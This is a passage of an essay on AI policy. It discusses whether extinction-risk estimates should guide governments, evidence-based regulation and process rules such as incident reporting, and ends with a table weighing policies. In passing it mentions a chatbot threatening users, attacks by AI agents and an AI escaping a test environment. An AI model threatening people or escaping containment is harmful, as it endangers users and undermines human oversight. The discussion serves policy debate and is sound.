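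Retention is hard to interpret even when the count is accurate. Teles and Schmitt mention a magazine's fellowship for young writers that regularly loses people to more prominent organisations. They consider this a success because the whole field benefits from the training. The contributor list for *Trust but Verify* raises the same problem. Since working on it, one of the 13 writers has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, one to Anthropic, and two to Coefficient Giving. All four could count as still working on AI policy, but the one at Anthropic now works for a company that the law regulates.

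A fellowship could learn more about its fellows' influence by tracing a few decisions in detail, including some where a fellow's advice seems to have made no difference. It would need to interview both the fellows and the officials who made the decisions, though the officials may not want to share the credit.

### Should estimates of extinction risk guide governments?

People in policy also have to justify their proposals to a public that may not share their view of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none of the three ways of producing such an estimate can provide that explanation.

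*Inductive* estimates come from past cases. An insurer, for example, predicts accidents from the records of similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. *Deductive* estimates come from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves *subjective* estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

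Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good forecasting record can solve the problem. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two forecasters apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with the Brier score.

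These huge numbers depend on the mix of questions. If every event had a true probability of 1 in 10,000, a thousand questions would usually be enough, because the cautious forecaster would expect ten events and typically see none. A test using only rare events could therefore expose someone who exaggerates small risks. It still wouldn't prove that skill at predicting events such as industrial accidents carries over to AI.

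Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to study it or make forecasts about it. If they had to trust anyone's numbers, they would trust the superforecasters'. That preference looks less justified now that both groups have underestimated AI progress and the superforecasters have underestimated it more. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using the estimates in public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. The candidate could therefore use an estimate to choose her job and still need other arguments for the laws she proposes.

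### If governments refuse to estimate

A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and remove 1 percent of whatever extinction risk exists. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, the rule is worth its cost when the risk is above 1 in 8,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or the rule less effective, even if it has estimated neither.

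Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that with stakes this large, this arithmetic would justify almost any restriction, and that the 1 percent is a guess. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. People exposed to the danger could reply that companies are imposing a risk on them without their consent, so the companies should bear the burden of proof instead. A commenter under the essay argues that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would make it worse.

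Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to setting a high bar for evidence before regulating. The companies that know most about AI choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a technology can work well until it suddenly fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did after nine successful launches. A government that waits for proof will therefore tend to do nothing about dangers that are hidden, hard to study or new.

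Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting. But tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be harmful, and a fair test would also include warnings that proved wrong.

Casper and colleagues' most useful distinction is between *substantive* rules, which limit what companies may do with AI, and *process* rules, which govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to document risks. They grant that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Some of the people they criticise may hold a similar view. In a 2024 proposal that Casper and colleagues quote, Bommasani and colleagues ask for strong evidence only before "highly committal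 policy".

### Rules that produce evidence

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large panel of experts, calls the underlying problem the *evidence dilemma*. As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe it, governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. Two years later, after the attacks by AI agents, he ordered plans that include some measures he had rejected, such as an emergency off switch. Someone who favours waiting can say that the evidence arrived before any catastrophe and that he responded to it. A critic can say that California lost two years, and that the next evidence of danger might be a catastrophe.

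Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence sooner, including registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They think the main drawback is paperwork, which they consider negligible beside the possible harm, but a badly designed reporting rule can also create false confidence by missing the incidents that matter. A reporting rule is also useful only if an official would act differently after reading the reports. Lawmakers could say in advance what would lead them to act. For example, a second escape from a test environment within a year could trigger compulsory outside testing.

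Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. The commenter adds that the policies should help if the risk is high. Applying both conditions to four proposals gives the following results.

| Policy | If the risk is negligible | If the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Help governments respond to cyberattacks and accidents | Give some warning that companies are losing control of their systems |
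| Protection for whistleblowers | Exposes fraud and ordinary safety failures | Exposes dangers that a company is hiding |
| Independent tests before release | Catch ordinary faults, at some cost and delay | Might catch a dangerous model, if the tests are good enough |
| A halt to training more capable models | Gives up large benefits for little gain | Might prevent a catastrophe or buy time to prepare |

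The first two are defensible on either assumption if the rules are well designed. So are independent tests if they are cheap or catch enough ordinary faults. The halt is not defensible on both, so anyone who proposes it has to argue that the risk is serious. A policy can meet both conditions and still not be enough. If the risk is high, a report that arrives 15 days after an incident may come too late.

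A candidate who works on incident reporting can defend her proposals without settling how likely extinction is. Within a few years, she can also check whether companies file reports and whether any official acts on them. If she thinks a catastrophe is likely within that time, she may reasonably prefer to campaign for a halt, but she will need to convince people who don't share her estimate.
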